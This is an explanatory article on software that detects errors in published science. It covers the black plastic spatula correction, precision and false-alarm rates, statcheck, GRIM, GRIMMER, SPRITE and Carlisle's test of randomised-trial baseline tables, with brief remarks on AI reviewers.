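# Automated error detection in published science and its lessons for AI critics

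## What an error checker does and how to judge one

Automated error detection is the use of software to find mistakes in research papers. Researchers have run such software over the published literature since about 2015. The early programs mostly extracted the numbers from a paper and used arithmetic to test whether they could all be true together. The newer ones are AI critics, which are AI models that read a piece of work and report errors in it, sometimes using tools such as a code interpreter. Each report of an error is called a flag. A well-known case from 2024 shows that how useful a flag is depends partly on facts that are not in the paper.

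That autumn the journal *Chemosphere* published a study of flame retardants in black plastic household goods, by two researchers at the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future and one at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. The casings of old televisions and computers contain these chemicals, and the researchers suspected that recycling was carrying them into toys and kitchen tools. They screened 203 products and found high levels in 17, according to Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists*. They also estimated that a person cooking with a contaminated utensil would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one of the chemicals, BDE-209. They compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) "reference dose", a daily amount unlikely to carry any health risk. The reference dose is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, which is 420,000 nanograms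 for a 60-kilogram adult, but the paper gave 42,000.

The estimated intake is 83% of a reference dose of 42,000, but only 8% of the correct figure, 420,000. Joe Schwarcz, a science communicator at McGill University in Montreal, noticed the missing zero and explained the calculation in *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?* (McGill Office for Science and Society). By then, Salon had told its readers that their favorite spatula could kill them. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) published *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* in December. They withdrew the statement that the intake "would approach" the reference dose, wrote that it was an order of magnitude lower, and added that the paper's overall conclusion was unaffected.

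### Four things a flag can mean

The multiplication shows only that 7,000, 60 and 42,000 cannot all be right. It doesn't show which of them is wrong. If the EPA's dose had been 700, then 42,000 and the alarming comparison would both have been correct, and the only error would have been a stray zero one line earlier. The lead author, Megan Liu, called the mistake a "typo". That seems too kind, since a typing error would have left the comparison unchanged, and here the comparison rested on the wrong figure. But to be sure that 7,000 is correct, somebody has to look it up.

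A flag can also point to a real mistake that leaves the conclusion standing. Toxic-Free Future's *Study correction does not impact conclusion* (2025) makes this case for the group's own study. It argues that the study set out to learn whether flame retardants from electronics end up in household products, that they do, and that the comparison with the reference dose wasn't in the highlights, abstract or conclusion. The argument has some merit, because correcting a multiplication doesn't change how much BDE-209 is in a spatula. Stuart Harrad, an environmental chemist at the University of Birmingham who had no part in the study, told Scientific American that the other findings "were perfectly plausible".

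Some mistakes overturn a conclusion, and the statistician Andrew Gelman thinks this one did, at least in part. In *How a simple math error sparked a panic* (2024), he imagines the reverse case, in which the paper reported an exposure of 8% of the reference dose and someone then showed that it was really 80%. Its authors would hardly have replied that their recommendations remained the same. Gelman grants that the advice to an individual cook might survive the correction. The advice to governments is harder to defend, because it conveys urgency, and urgency depends on the size of the risk. So the mistake left one of the paper's claims intact and overturned another, and whether it "affects the conclusion" depends on which claim a reader considers the main one, which recalculation can't settle.

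The most serious meaning of "error" is misconduct, and nothing in the spatula case suggests it. Gelman has a more ordinary explanation, which is that the wrong number suited the authors' story so well that they had no reason to double-check it. Proof of fabrication usually has to come from outside the paper, because an honest mistake and a forged table can look identical in print. Retraction Watch's *Viral paper on black plastic kitchen utensils earns second correction* appears on a page with older cases from the same journal, *Chemosphere*. In one of them, a member of the author's own institution told the journal that the data were invented. *PLOS ONE* retracted three papers from a research group in Chandigarh, India, on the stated ground that no underlying data existed.

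A checker that sees only the paper can therefore seldom identify which of the four it has found. It lacks the raw data, any knowledge of what the researchers did or meant, and often the works they relied on. The spatula study also illustrates the last of these gaps. In July 2025 a second *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2025) cut the exposure estimate itself from 34,700 to 7,900 nanograms a day, about 2% of the reference dose. The researchers had misread a formula in a 2018 paper on cooking with contaminated utensils. Simple arithmetic was enough to catch the first error, but catching this one required the 2018 paper. The correction also weakens the researchers' defence, because the abstract included the 34,700 figure, though not the comparison with the reference dose. Retraction Watch reported that Mark Jones, an industrial chemist who has followed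 the case, told the journal in a letter that errors still remain and that they justify rewriting the abstract and conclusions, "if not a retraction". The researchers maintain that their core findings are unchanged.

Some AI critics fetch the cited works. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put errors, including misquoted sources, into 15 astrophysics papers and ran twelve reviewing systems on them. The one system that always had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 47% of the citation errors, and no other caught more than 27%. That system had no advantage on 15 machine-learning papers, apparently because the models already knew that literature.

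### Counting right and wrong flags

Judging a checker takes more than one number. The table below gives invented counts for a checker that searched 1,000 papers for one kind of error and flagged each paper at most once. Someone later determined whether each paper actually contained the error.

| | Papers with the error | Sound papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
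| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of papers that contain the error, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The checker also raises 45 false alarms, which are flags on something correct. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, 80 of 125, or 64%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound papers that the checker flags, 45 of 900, or 5%.

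Precision and the false-alarm rate both concern false alarms, and people often confuse them. This checker wrongly flags only one sound paper in twenty, yet more than a third of its flags are wrong. Both figures count the same 45 papers, but the first divides them by all the sound papers and the second by all the flags. Precision also depends on the base rate, so the same checker can have high precision on one collection of papers and low precision on another.

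Recall means little by itself, since a program that flagged everything would have perfect recall. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had a similar problem. The study sent two papers by AI agents to several AI reviewing tools and to human experts. The tools reliably rejected the agents' drafts, and the experts agreed that neither paper was good enough. But because the test included no good paper, nobody could tell whether the tools had recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) has a related gap, which it acknowledges. That test counted how many of 100 errors the tester had planted in papers each system caught, and every system missed the same seven. But it did not measure how many of the systems' other complaints were false.

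The number of flags a checker raises can differ from the number of real errors. The publisher Frontiers has a tool that flags about 5% of manuscripts for problems with their references, and Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that some of those flags are unfounded. The true share of manuscripts with bad references could be lower than 5%, or higher if the tool misses many.

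Readers of this literature should also know that "false-positive rate" has two meanings. In statistics it normally means what is here called the false-alarm rate, but several studies of AI critics use it for the share of flags that are false, which is one minus precision. Zubeldia and colleagues use it in this second sense. They ran each reviewer on clean copies, the same papers without the planted errors, and measured the fraction of its flags that were clearly false, keeping doubtful ones separate. For most systems the result was below 10%. That is a good figure, but it is not the share of sound papers that were wrongly flagged. A reviewer that raised ten points about every paper and got one wrong each time would score 10%, and every author would receive a false alarm.

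*sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes a program that checks references and cross-references in manuscripts, reports a much worse figure under the same name. A language model judged 379 of the program's findings and called 14% true, 60% false and 26% uncertain, which the paper describes as a high "FPR". Precision, as the term is used here, is between 14% and 40%, depending on how many of the uncertain findings are true. Most of the false alarms came from one kind of check, which searches databases by title for references that lack an identifier. The program's plain text checks raised almost none.

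Journalists face the same ambiguity. A March 2025 news article in *Nature* introduced "the rate of false positives" and then said that the system used by the Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort named after the kitchen-utensil error, was wrong about an error around 10% of the time. If that were a false-alarm rate, checking 100,000 sound papers would produce 10,000 false alarms. *AI Checks Papers for Errors*, by the blogger lennxa, quotes the passage and takes the 10% to be the share of flags that are false, which fits the wording better. On that reading, 10 out of 100 flags would be false, however many papers the system had read.

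### The kinds of check

Much of the older software checks statistical tests, which are reported with three numbers. Suppose researchers compare two groups of 20 people. The test statistic measures how far apart the groups are relative to the random scatter in the data. The degrees of freedom measure how much independent information there was for estimating that scatter. Here there are 38, the 40 people minus one for each group average. The p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least this extreme if there were really no difference between the groups. By convention, many fields call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

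A checker can recompute the p-value because the test statistic and degrees of freedom determine it. For example, a t statistic (the usual one for comparing two averages) of 1.90 with 38 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.065 in the standard two-sided test. If a paper reports 0.09 instead, that is an inconsistency. If it reports 0.04, the inconsistency is also a decision error, because it changes whether the result counts as significant.

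Recomputing numbers in this way is the oldest kind of automated check. The program statcheck does it for p-values, and a test called GRIM does something similar for averages of whole numbers. Other tools look for odd wording or for patterns that are possible but unlikely in honest data. A language model can read the whole paper and flag problems in anything from a sum to the logic of an argument. Statcheck had no p-value to check in the spatula study, but Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) reports that researchers soon showed an AI model could have found the missing zero in seconds. The most demanding check is to rerun the authors' code on their data, which requires them to have shared both.

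### More papers than people can read

Human reviewers were already missing errors before AI began writing papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI research, blames heavy workloads and notes that an unnoticed error can spread into later work that builds on it. AI-written papers, whose experiments and text come mainly from an AI agent, add to that workload and are cheap to produce. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents produced papers good enough for a conference workshop for under $15 each.

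For *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a topic, tools and access to the literature, supplied no scientific ideas, and told the agents to keep going. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, whole draft papers and formal proofs on five subjects in optimization and the physical sciences. The two researchers estimate that reviewing all of it would take them months, and they found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. They also point out that journals assume an author has examined the work before a reviewer sees it, and that this first examination doesn't happen when one person can produce more than they can read.

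The same paper cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) suggests error detection as one of the more objective tasks for testing AI reviewing agents. The *Nature* article of March 2025 put the price of AI error checking at between 15 cents and a few dollars per paper. But somebody who knew the subject still had to confirm each alleged error, so every false alarm took up some of that person's time. Steve Newman, who founded the Black Spatula Project, said that finding such people was its greatest bottleneck.

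## Recomputing reported numbers

Researchers have studied statcheck more than any other error checker. Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, two methodologists in the Netherlands, wrote this free program in the mid-2010s to recompute p-values. It relies on psychologists reporting their tests in a fixed format prescribed by the American Psychological Association (APA), such as "t(28) = 1.80, p < .05". Here t is the kind of test, 28 is the degrees of freedom, 1.80 is the test statistic, and p < .05 is the reported p-value. In *Making error detection easier* (2015), a guest post for Retraction Watch, Nuijten wrote that the one requirement for such a program to work in a field is a very specific reporting standard.

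### From article to flag

Statcheck first converts an article from PDF or HTML into plain text. This step loses some results, because some publishers print signs such as "<" and "=" as images, which the conversion drops. The program then searches the text for the APA pattern. The original version looked for five statistics: t, F, Z, correlations (r) and chi-square (χ²), according to Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015). From each match, Statcheck takes the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, calculates the p-value they imply, and compares it with the p-value in the paper.

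A two-tailed test counts a large difference in either direction as evidence, while a one-tailed test counts only a difference in the direction the researchers predicted. In the example above, a t of 1.80 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a two-tailed p-value of about .08. The one-tailed value is half that, about .04, if the difference went in the predicted direction. So "p < .05" is a decision error if the test was two-tailed and correct if it was one-tailed. The printed result is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which applies without knowing what the researchers planned.

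Statcheck treats every test as two-tailed unless the user switches on a rather crude rule. Under that rule, it searches the whole article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". If it finds one of these words, it accepts any p-value that would be correct for a one-tailed test. A paper that mentions a single one-tailed test therefore gets the same leniency on all its other tests, while statcheck wrongly flags a one-tailed test that a paper describes in different words. The program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, adds a rarer case. If the difference went against the prediction, the correct one-tailed p-value in the example would be about .96, and statcheck would wrongly flag a paper that reported it.

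The comparison also has to allow for rounding. Suppose a paper reports "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". A t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, which looks like a decision error. But the printed 2.0 could be any value between 1.95 and 2.05, and the p-values across that range run from .0613 down to .0498. Since some of them are below .05, the printed numbers could all be right, and statcheck doesn't flag the result. Statcheck also passes some results that a human reader would suspect. In the manual's example, a paper calls a result significant and reports "t(99) = 1.95, p = .05". The recomputed p-value is .054, which is above the threshold, but the result passes because .054 rounds to .05.

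Statcheck labels a result that fails the comparison "Error" and adds the label "DecisionError" if it is a decision error. Neither label shows which number is wrong. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of an author who misplaces a decimal point and types "F(2,56) = 1.203, p < .001" when the statistic was 12.03. Statcheck would report a decision error, although the p-value and the conclusion are correct.

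### Half of the papers, a tenth of the p-values

Nuijten and colleagues wrote statcheck to run it on a large literature. They downloaded 30,717 articles published between 1985 and 2013 in eight journals that publish psychology. Statcheck could read tests in 16,695 of them, which contained 258,105 p-values. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had at least one decision error, which they call a "gross inconsistency".

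The same audit found much lower error rates per p-value than per paper, because a paper with many tests has many chances to contain a mistake. Only 9.7% of p-values were inconsistent, and 1.4% were decision errors. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the largest share of papers with an inconsistency, 57.6%, but its rate per p-value was among the lowest of the eight journals because its papers contained so many p-values. Comparisons of error rates between fields, or between human and AI authors, will have the same problem if they count papers and the papers differ in length.

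Most of the inconsistencies look like accidents, since nobody gains much by printing .37 instead of .38. The decision errors are a little more troubling because they tend to favor significant results. They affected 1.56% of the p-values that papers presented as significant and 0.97% of those presented as nonsignificant. Nuijten and colleagues offer three explanations and can't choose between them. Some researchers may round down on purpose, which about a fifth of psychologists admitted to in an earlier survey. Others may fail to double-check a number they were hoping for, as Gelman suspects happened with the black spatulas. Or the mistakes may fall evenly in both directions, with journals preferring to publish the papers in which a mistake produced a significant result.

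The reported p-values were significant in 76.6% of cases and the recomputed ones in 74.4%, so these errors inflated the share of significant findings by about two percentage points. That is a modest effect for a problem that affects half of the papers. The audit also found that both kinds of error had held steady or declined since 1985.

### What statcheck misses

To test how far statcheck could be trusted, Nuijten and colleagues compared it with a 2011 study by Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, who had extracted and verified 1,148 significant test results by hand from 49 psychology papers. Statcheck extracted 775 results from the same papers, or 67.5% as many. That percentage slightly overstates its coverage, because 58 of the 775 came from footnotes, methods sections and other places that the hand coders had left out. In *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, Nuijten (2018) writes that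 the program detects roughly 60% of reported statistics.

Two reporting habits explain most of the gap. In 201 cases, another number came between the test statistic and the p-value, as in "F(2, 70) = 4.48, MSE = 6.61, p < .02". Another 150 results were in tables, where the degrees of freedom often appear once in a caption rather than beside each test.

Statcheck flagged somewhat too many of the results it did read. With the one-tailed rule switched on, it marked 56 results as inconsistent, while the hand coders had found 49 in their larger set. It marked 8 decision errors, and the hand coders had found 10. Eleven of the surplus flags came from just two papers that had applied a statistical correction the program can't take into account. Several others arose because statcheck is designed to count "p = .000" as an error, since a p-value can't be exactly zero, while the hand coders had accepted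 it as rounding. The one-tailed rule removed eight false alarms but also caused statcheck to miss six real inconsistencies.

Nuijten and colleagues recommended the program for estimating how common inconsistencies are in a large literature and for giving a first indication of them in a single paper. In the second case, they said a person should then check every flag by hand.

### The dispute over its accuracy

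In 2016, statcheck reports on thousands of papers appeared on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, and the program's accuracy began to matter to many authors. The psychologist Thomas Schmidt wrote the most detailed criticism, *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016). He objected mainly to false alarms on corrected p-values. A researcher who runs five tests on the same data has five chances of a fluke, and one common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to multiply each p-value by five. The corrected p-value is sound, but statcheck flags it because it no longer matches the test statistic printed beside it. Schmidt ran the program on one of his own papers and got 4 correct flags and 14 false alarms.

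The developers first answered, in Retraction Watch's *Statcheck response* (2016), that they had clearly noted the program's shortcomings in their publications. They had, but they had played this one down. In the 2015 audit, they had searched the 30,717 articles for "Bonferroni", found it in only 96, and concluded that corrections were too rare to matter. Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues studied the question more fully in *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). They conceded that corrections were more common than first estimated, and they found numerous inconsistencies among results with one type of correction. They also showed that corrections did not cause the high error rates in the audit.

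It is somewhat debatable whether these flags are false alarms. Nuijten and Polanin (2020), in *statcheck*, advise authors to adjust every number in a result or none of them, or to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests and leave the p-values alone. If a paper follows this advice, statcheck has nothing to flag and readers can redo the arithmetic. The advice is good, but an author who made a legitimate correction and is then told it is an "error" has received a false alarm in any ordinary sense of the word.

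The two camps also published accuracy figures that seem to describe different programs. Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues reported a recall of 85.3% to 100%, depending on the settings, and an overall accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%. Schmidt reanalysed their results and arrived at a recall of 51.8% and a precision of 60.4%, with 435 tests unread. In fact the numbers are compatible. Schmidt's percentages and the low end of the developers' range all fit one set of counts, for the 1,120 hand-coded tests that remained after a journal retracted one of the 49 papers:

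| | Inconsistent | Consistent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and flagged | 29 | 19 | 48 |
| Read, not flagged | 5 | 632 | 637 |
| Not read | 22 | 413 | 435 |
| All | 56 | 1,064 | 1,120 |

Statcheck flagged 29 inconsistencies, which is 85.3% of the 34 in the tests it had read but only 51.8% of the 56 in all the tests. The developers left out the unread tests, while Schmidt counted the errors in them as misses. An author who wants to know whether a paper is free of such errors needs Schmidt's figure. Statcheck's website still quotes an accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9% for "extracted results", which means only the tests that statcheck has read.

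The table also shows how the program could be more than 96% accurate even though 19 of its 48 flags were false alarms. Only about one in twenty of the tests was inconsistent. The program wrongly flagged just 3% of the consistent tests it read, but there were so many consistent tests that these false alarms made up 40% of its flags. With a base rate this low, high accuracy is weak evidence that a program detects errors well, because a program that never flagged anything would have been correct on about 95% of the tests it read.

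Leaving out the tests that statcheck didn't read hardly changes the 2015 audit's estimate, because the share of inconsistencies was about 5% both in those tests and in the ones it read. A checker that skips a third of the material at random is adequate for surveying a literature but not for checking a single manuscript.

The most recent attack on statcheck also complains mainly about results the program fails to read. In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024) tested it on 187 short strings of invented results. Many trivial departures from APA format kept it from detecting a result: a semicolon in place of a comma, square brackets around the degrees of freedom, a missing comma before the p-value, or a comma in a large number, as in "t(1,234)". A spell checker ought to catch some of these slips. Böschen adds that statcheck omits unreadable results from its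 output without comment. At a publisher such as PsychOpen, which has run the program on every accepted article since 2017, a result may therefore pass without being checked.

Böschen's other objection is that statcheck raises false alarms. It mistakes far too many strings for chi-square tests. Given 52 strings such as "A(12)=.3, p<.05", one for each upper- and lower-case letter, statcheck detected 46 and treated 43 of them as chi-square tests. The same fault affects R², a common measure of how well a statistical model fits. Statcheck reads "R^2(12) = .3, p < .05" as a chi-square result, computes a p-value of 1, and reports a decision error.

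Invented strings can show that a fault exists, but not how often it matters. One such fault affected 173 of the 258,105 results in the audit, because an earlier version of the program misread t and F tests labelled "t2" and "F2" as chi-square tests. Removing those results lowered the share of inconsistent p-values by 0.05 percentage points. Böschen's remedy also deserves some caution because he wrote a competing program, get.stats. It extracted all 187 strings, but he says it isn't designed to be a spell checker for results.

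His criticism of the coverage is harder to answer, and it is stronger outside psychology. When Nuijten and Polanin ran statcheck on 402 social science meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), only 87 contained any test in a format it could read. Of those 87, 39.1% had an inconsistency and 8% had a decision error, but the rates for the other 315 are unknown.

### Averages that cannot exist

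Statcheck needs a significance test, but GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) needs only an average and a sample size. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised GRIM for whole-number data, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7 or counts of children.

If every answer is a whole number, so is their total, and the mean of 28 answers must be a whole number divided by 28. Suppose a paper reports a mean of 3.47 from 28 people. Multiplying 3.47 by 28 gives 97.16, so the closest possible totals are 97 and 98. But 97/28 rounds to 3.46 and 98/28 is 3.50, so no set of 28 whole-number answers has a mean that rounds to 3.47.

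The same reasoning shows how many errors the test can catch. A mean reported to two decimals has 100 possible endings, from .00 to .99, and a sample of 28 people can produce only 28 of them. If a slip replaced the correct ending with a random one, GRIM would catch about 72 out of 100 such slips. It would catch 90 with a sample of 10 people and 50 with a sample of 50. With 100 or more people, the possible means are at most 0.01 apart, so every ending can occur and the test catches nothing. If means were reported to three decimals, the test could catch errors in samples of just under 1,000.

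Questionnaires often limit GRIM further, because researchers commonly ask several questions on one subject and average the answers. If each of the 28 people answered four questions, the mean is the sum of 112 whole numbers divided by 112, and GRIM can't test it when it is reported to two decimals. Real errors also aren't random. An author who copies the mean from the wrong row of a table will usually copy a number that is possible for that sample size, so GRIM won't catch the mistake.

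An impossible mean proves that something in the report is wrong or missing, but the mean itself may be correct. If 30 people had answered the question, a mean of 3.47 would be possible, because 104/30 is 3.467. The paper may have misstated the group size or failed to mention that the scale allowed half points. A checker also has to allow for differences in rounding. A total of 25 from 8 people gives a mean of exactly 3.125, which one program prints as 3.12 and another as 3.13, so the checker has to accept both.

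Brown and Heathers (2017), in *The GRIM Test*, tried the method on 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. They could apply it to only 71 (27%), of which 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several. They then asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received it for nine. All nine had at least one reporting error, and three needed extensive corrections.

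Nine out of nine is an excellent result for a checker, but the sample is small and includes only authors who agreed to share their data. Those who refused may have had more to hide, or they may have simply lost the files. For the articles without data, the reason for the impossible means remains unknown.

### Standard deviations and whole datasets

GRIMMER applies the same idea to the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around their mean. The calculation uses the sum of the squared answers, and if the answers are whole numbers, that sum is a whole number as well. Write n for the number of people, T for the total of their answers, Q for the sum of the squared answers and s for the standard deviation. Then

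Q = (n − 1)s² + T²/n

Suppose a paper reports a mean of 3.50 and a standard deviation of 1.21 for 28 people whose scores are all whole numbers. The sum of the scores, T, is 98, so T²/n is 343. The unrounded standard deviation lies between 1.205 and 1.215, which puts the sum of the squared scores, Q, between 382.2 and 382.9. Q must be a whole number, and there is none in that range, so the reported standard deviation is impossible.

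A reported standard deviation of 1.22 is impossible for a subtler reason. The only whole number it allows for Q is 383, which is odd. But a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so Q must be even whenever T is, and here T is 98. The nearest possible standard deviations are 1.20 and 1.23. Both impossible values would look ordinary to a reader, and the mean of 3.50 would have passed GRIM.

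SPRITE, which Enago's *Here's How You Can Identify Errors in Your Research Data* also credits to Heathers and Brown, is a method for rebuilding the data. It starts with a set of answers that has the right mean, then repeatedly raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount until the standard deviation also matches. For a mean of 3.50 and a standard deviation of 1.20, it could start with 14 people who answered 3 and 14 who answered 4. Changing eight of the 3s to 2 and eight of the 4s to 5 gives the right standard deviation.

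This isn't the only solution. One 7, three 5s, eleven 4s, six 3s and seven 2s have the same mean and standard deviation. SPRITE therefore produces many candidate datasets, and the user looks at what they have in common. If no dataset within the limits of the scale fits, the report contains an error. If every dataset that fits includes something absurd, such as a person who ate several kilograms of carrots at one sitting, the report is suspicious. This is weaker evidence of an error than an impossible mean, because a reader can accept the arithmetic and still disagree about what is absurd.

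### Narrow rules and AI critics

Statcheck and GRIM are appealing because nobody has to trust them. An author who receives a flag can redo the calculation in a minute or two with a calculator or a free web page, and find either the mistake or the reason the flag is wrong, such as a corrected p-value. Schmidt could count 14 false alarms on his own paper because each flag was one definite claim. An AI critic's complaint that a study's controls are inadequate might well be more important than a misprinted p-value, but the study's author could dispute it for weeks.

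The drawback of these checkers is that they cover only some of the literature. GRIM could test about a quarter of the articles in its own trial sample, and statcheck reads about 60% of the tests in papers that suit it. A checker of this kind should at least report how much it skipped. Statcheck partly does this, since its detailed output includes the share of a paper's p-values that appeared in the full APA format, which roughly indicates how many tests it missed.

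A language model can widen the coverage by finding test results in whatever format a paper reports them, while ordinary code recomputes them. Pleunes (2025) tested this combination in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. In articles whose web version contained all the results, it detected 98.4% of them, and its accuracy was 97% to 99%, about the same as statcheck's.

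The same approach worked badly for GRIM and found few of the impossible means. The mean may be in a table, the sample size in the methods section and the answer scale in an appendix, and the model often failed to identify whether the data were whole numbers. Newer models would probably do better, since the difficulty was in reading the paper rather than in calculating. In either version, a flag still depends on a few numbers and one formula, so an author who suspects a misreading can look up those numbers in the paper.

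## Screening for unlikely data and suspicious text

Statcheck and GRIM detect numbers that contradict each other. Other programs flag papers whose numbers are possible but unlikely, or whose wording resembles that of known fakes. Arithmetic is enough to establish a contradiction, but calling a table unlikely also requires an assumption about what honest tables look like. If that assumption is wrong, many of the flags will be too.

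### Trials whose groups are too alike

In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments to patients at random, so the groups should differ at the start only by chance. Reports of such trials usually include a baseline table of each group's average age, weight and other characteristics. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist at Torbay Hospital in England, tests whether the differences in that table are about as large as chance would produce. NPR (2018) reported that he began after he complained to an anaesthesia journal about one researcher's suspicious data and the editor told him to prove it. Carlisle analysed more than 160 trials by the researcher, Yoshitaka Fujii, and found that proper randomisation would almost never produce such tables. Journals have since retracted more than 160 of Fujii's papers.

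The test starts with a p-value for each characteristic in the table. Nick Brown, one of the inventors of GRIM, reran some of Carlisle's calculations in *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs* (Brown, 2017). He gives the example of two groups of 100 people with average ages of 43.31 and 42.74 and standard deviations of 8.71 and 8.52. The p-value is about .64, which means random allocation would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. If the allocation was random, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so a value above .9 (two very similar groups) should come up one time in ten. Someone who invents a baseline table will probably try to make the groups look alike, and may produce several such values in a row without realising it.

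Carlisle then combines the p-values, mainly with Stouffer's formula. He converts each one into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve, so that .50 becomes 0 and .95 becomes about 1.64. He adds up the z-scores and divides the total by the square root of how many there are. In Brown's illustration, the p-values .95, .84, .43, .75 and .92 have z-scores that add up to 4.54. Dividing by the square root of 5 gives 2.03. This is weak evidence, because about 2% of honest trials would score that high by chance. Adding five more p-values between .78 and .87 lowers that figure to 0.2%. A combined result at the opposite extreme would mean that the groups differ too much.

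In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), Carlisle applied the test to 5,087 trials published between 2000 and 2015 in six anaesthesia journals, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Of the 5,015 unretracted trials, 15.2% had a combined p-value within .05 of 0 or 1, compared with the 10% expected by chance. For 82 of them, the p-value was within .0001 of 0 or 1, compared with about one expected by chance.

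So luck is a poor explanation for those 82 trials, but fraud isn't the only other one. Carlisle's abstract also lists unintentional error, correlated variables and poor methodology. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Data in dozens of clinical trials may have been ‘deliberately falsified’* (2017) put the most alarming possibility in its headline, although the doctor it quoted also mentioned "plain simple mistakes".

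The strict threshold also caught only 8 of the 72 retracted trials, 7 of them by Fujii and colleagues. This isn't a fair measure of recall, because journals retract some trials for inadequate ethical approval, which no baseline table would reveal. But Joachim Boldt and Scott Reuben, two other anaesthetists with many retractions, stood out only under a looser rule, which required two or more trials by the same author past a threshold of 1 in 100. That rule also picked out 21 authors with unretracted trials.

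### What the New England Journal found

NEJM had published 934 of the trials, and Carlisle flagged 11 of them. The journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, said in CBS News' *Why a major study on the Mediterranean diet was retracted* that it contacted each flagged trial's authors and resolved ten cases within a week. Carlisle was wrong in five cases. In another five, the authors had confused standard errors with standard deviations, according to an editors' note quoted in Springston's *Researchers Revisit Landmark Nutrition Trial*. The journal corrected those papers. Only the eleventh flag revealed a problem with the randomisation.

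Standard errors and standard deviations are easy to confuse, and the mistake has a large effect. A standard error describes how uncertain a group's average is, and in a group of 100 it is a tenth of the standard deviation. If the report on the two groups above had printed the standard errors, 0.87 and 0.85, and called them standard deviations, the same half-year gap in age would have had a p-value below 1 in 100,000. Labelling standard deviations as standard errors makes groups look far too similar. In a psoriasis trial that Brown checked, Carlisle had accepted the paper's label of "standard error", which implied that the patients' ages had a standard deviation of around 80 years. Correcting the label for age raised the combined p-value from .006 to .79.

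At NEJM, the test was better at finding errors in general than at finding faulty randomisation or fraud. Six of its 11 flags pointed to a real error in the paper, a precision of 55%. Only one pointed to faulty randomisation, and none to fraud as far as Drazen could tell. JAMA's editor told CBS News that the journal had not done a systematic review, so there is no second set of results to compare.

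The eleventh trial was PREDIMED, the most influential trial of the Mediterranean diet. It had assigned 7,447 people in Spain to a Mediterranean diet with free olive oil, the same diet with free nuts, or advice to eat less fat. In 2013 it reported about 30% fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the Mediterranean diets. When the lead author, Miguel Ángel Martínez González, saw Carlisle's analysis, he audited the trial. NPR reported that he found couples who joined together had received the same diet, and that the investigator at one of the 11 sites had put an entire village on one diet without telling the other investigators. People in a village tend to resemble each other, so assigning them as a block leaves larger differences between groups than assigning them one by one. Carlisle's test can detect such differences, but the audit was needed to find that a village had been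 assigned as a block.

NEJM retracted the paper in June 2018 and published a new version, Estruch and colleagues' *Primary prevention of cardiovascular disease with a Mediterranean diet* (2018). The benefits were about the same as before, even when the analysis excluded the 1,588 participants (21%) whose assignment broke or may have broken the protocol, but the new version no longer claims that the diet caused the benefits.

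Bastian (2018), in *A Mediterranean diet trial's retraction and republication leaves a trail of questions*, is not convinced that the result survived. The researchers published no protocol for the new analysis and no detailed breakdown of heart attacks, strokes and deaths among the remaining 5,859 people. Bastian also points out that two Cochrane reviews, systematic summaries of medical evidence, had already excluded the trial because of its control group. The control group at first received only a leaflet, while people on the Mediterranean diets had regular training sessions. This flaw is arguably worse than the one involving the village, and no test of the baseline table could have found it.

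### Other innocent causes

Stouffer's formula is valid only if the characteristics in the table are independent, and often they aren't. For example, taller people tend to weigh more. A trial in children with hepatitis B ranked as the seventh most suspicious in NEJM, with a combined p-value of 2 in 100,000. Its table had three scores of liver damage, one of which was the sum of the other two. When Brown left out the sum, the p-value rose to about 1 in 1,000. The two remaining scores are probably correlated as well. Carlisle had noted the correlation between the scores in his spreadsheet but hadn't adjusted for it.

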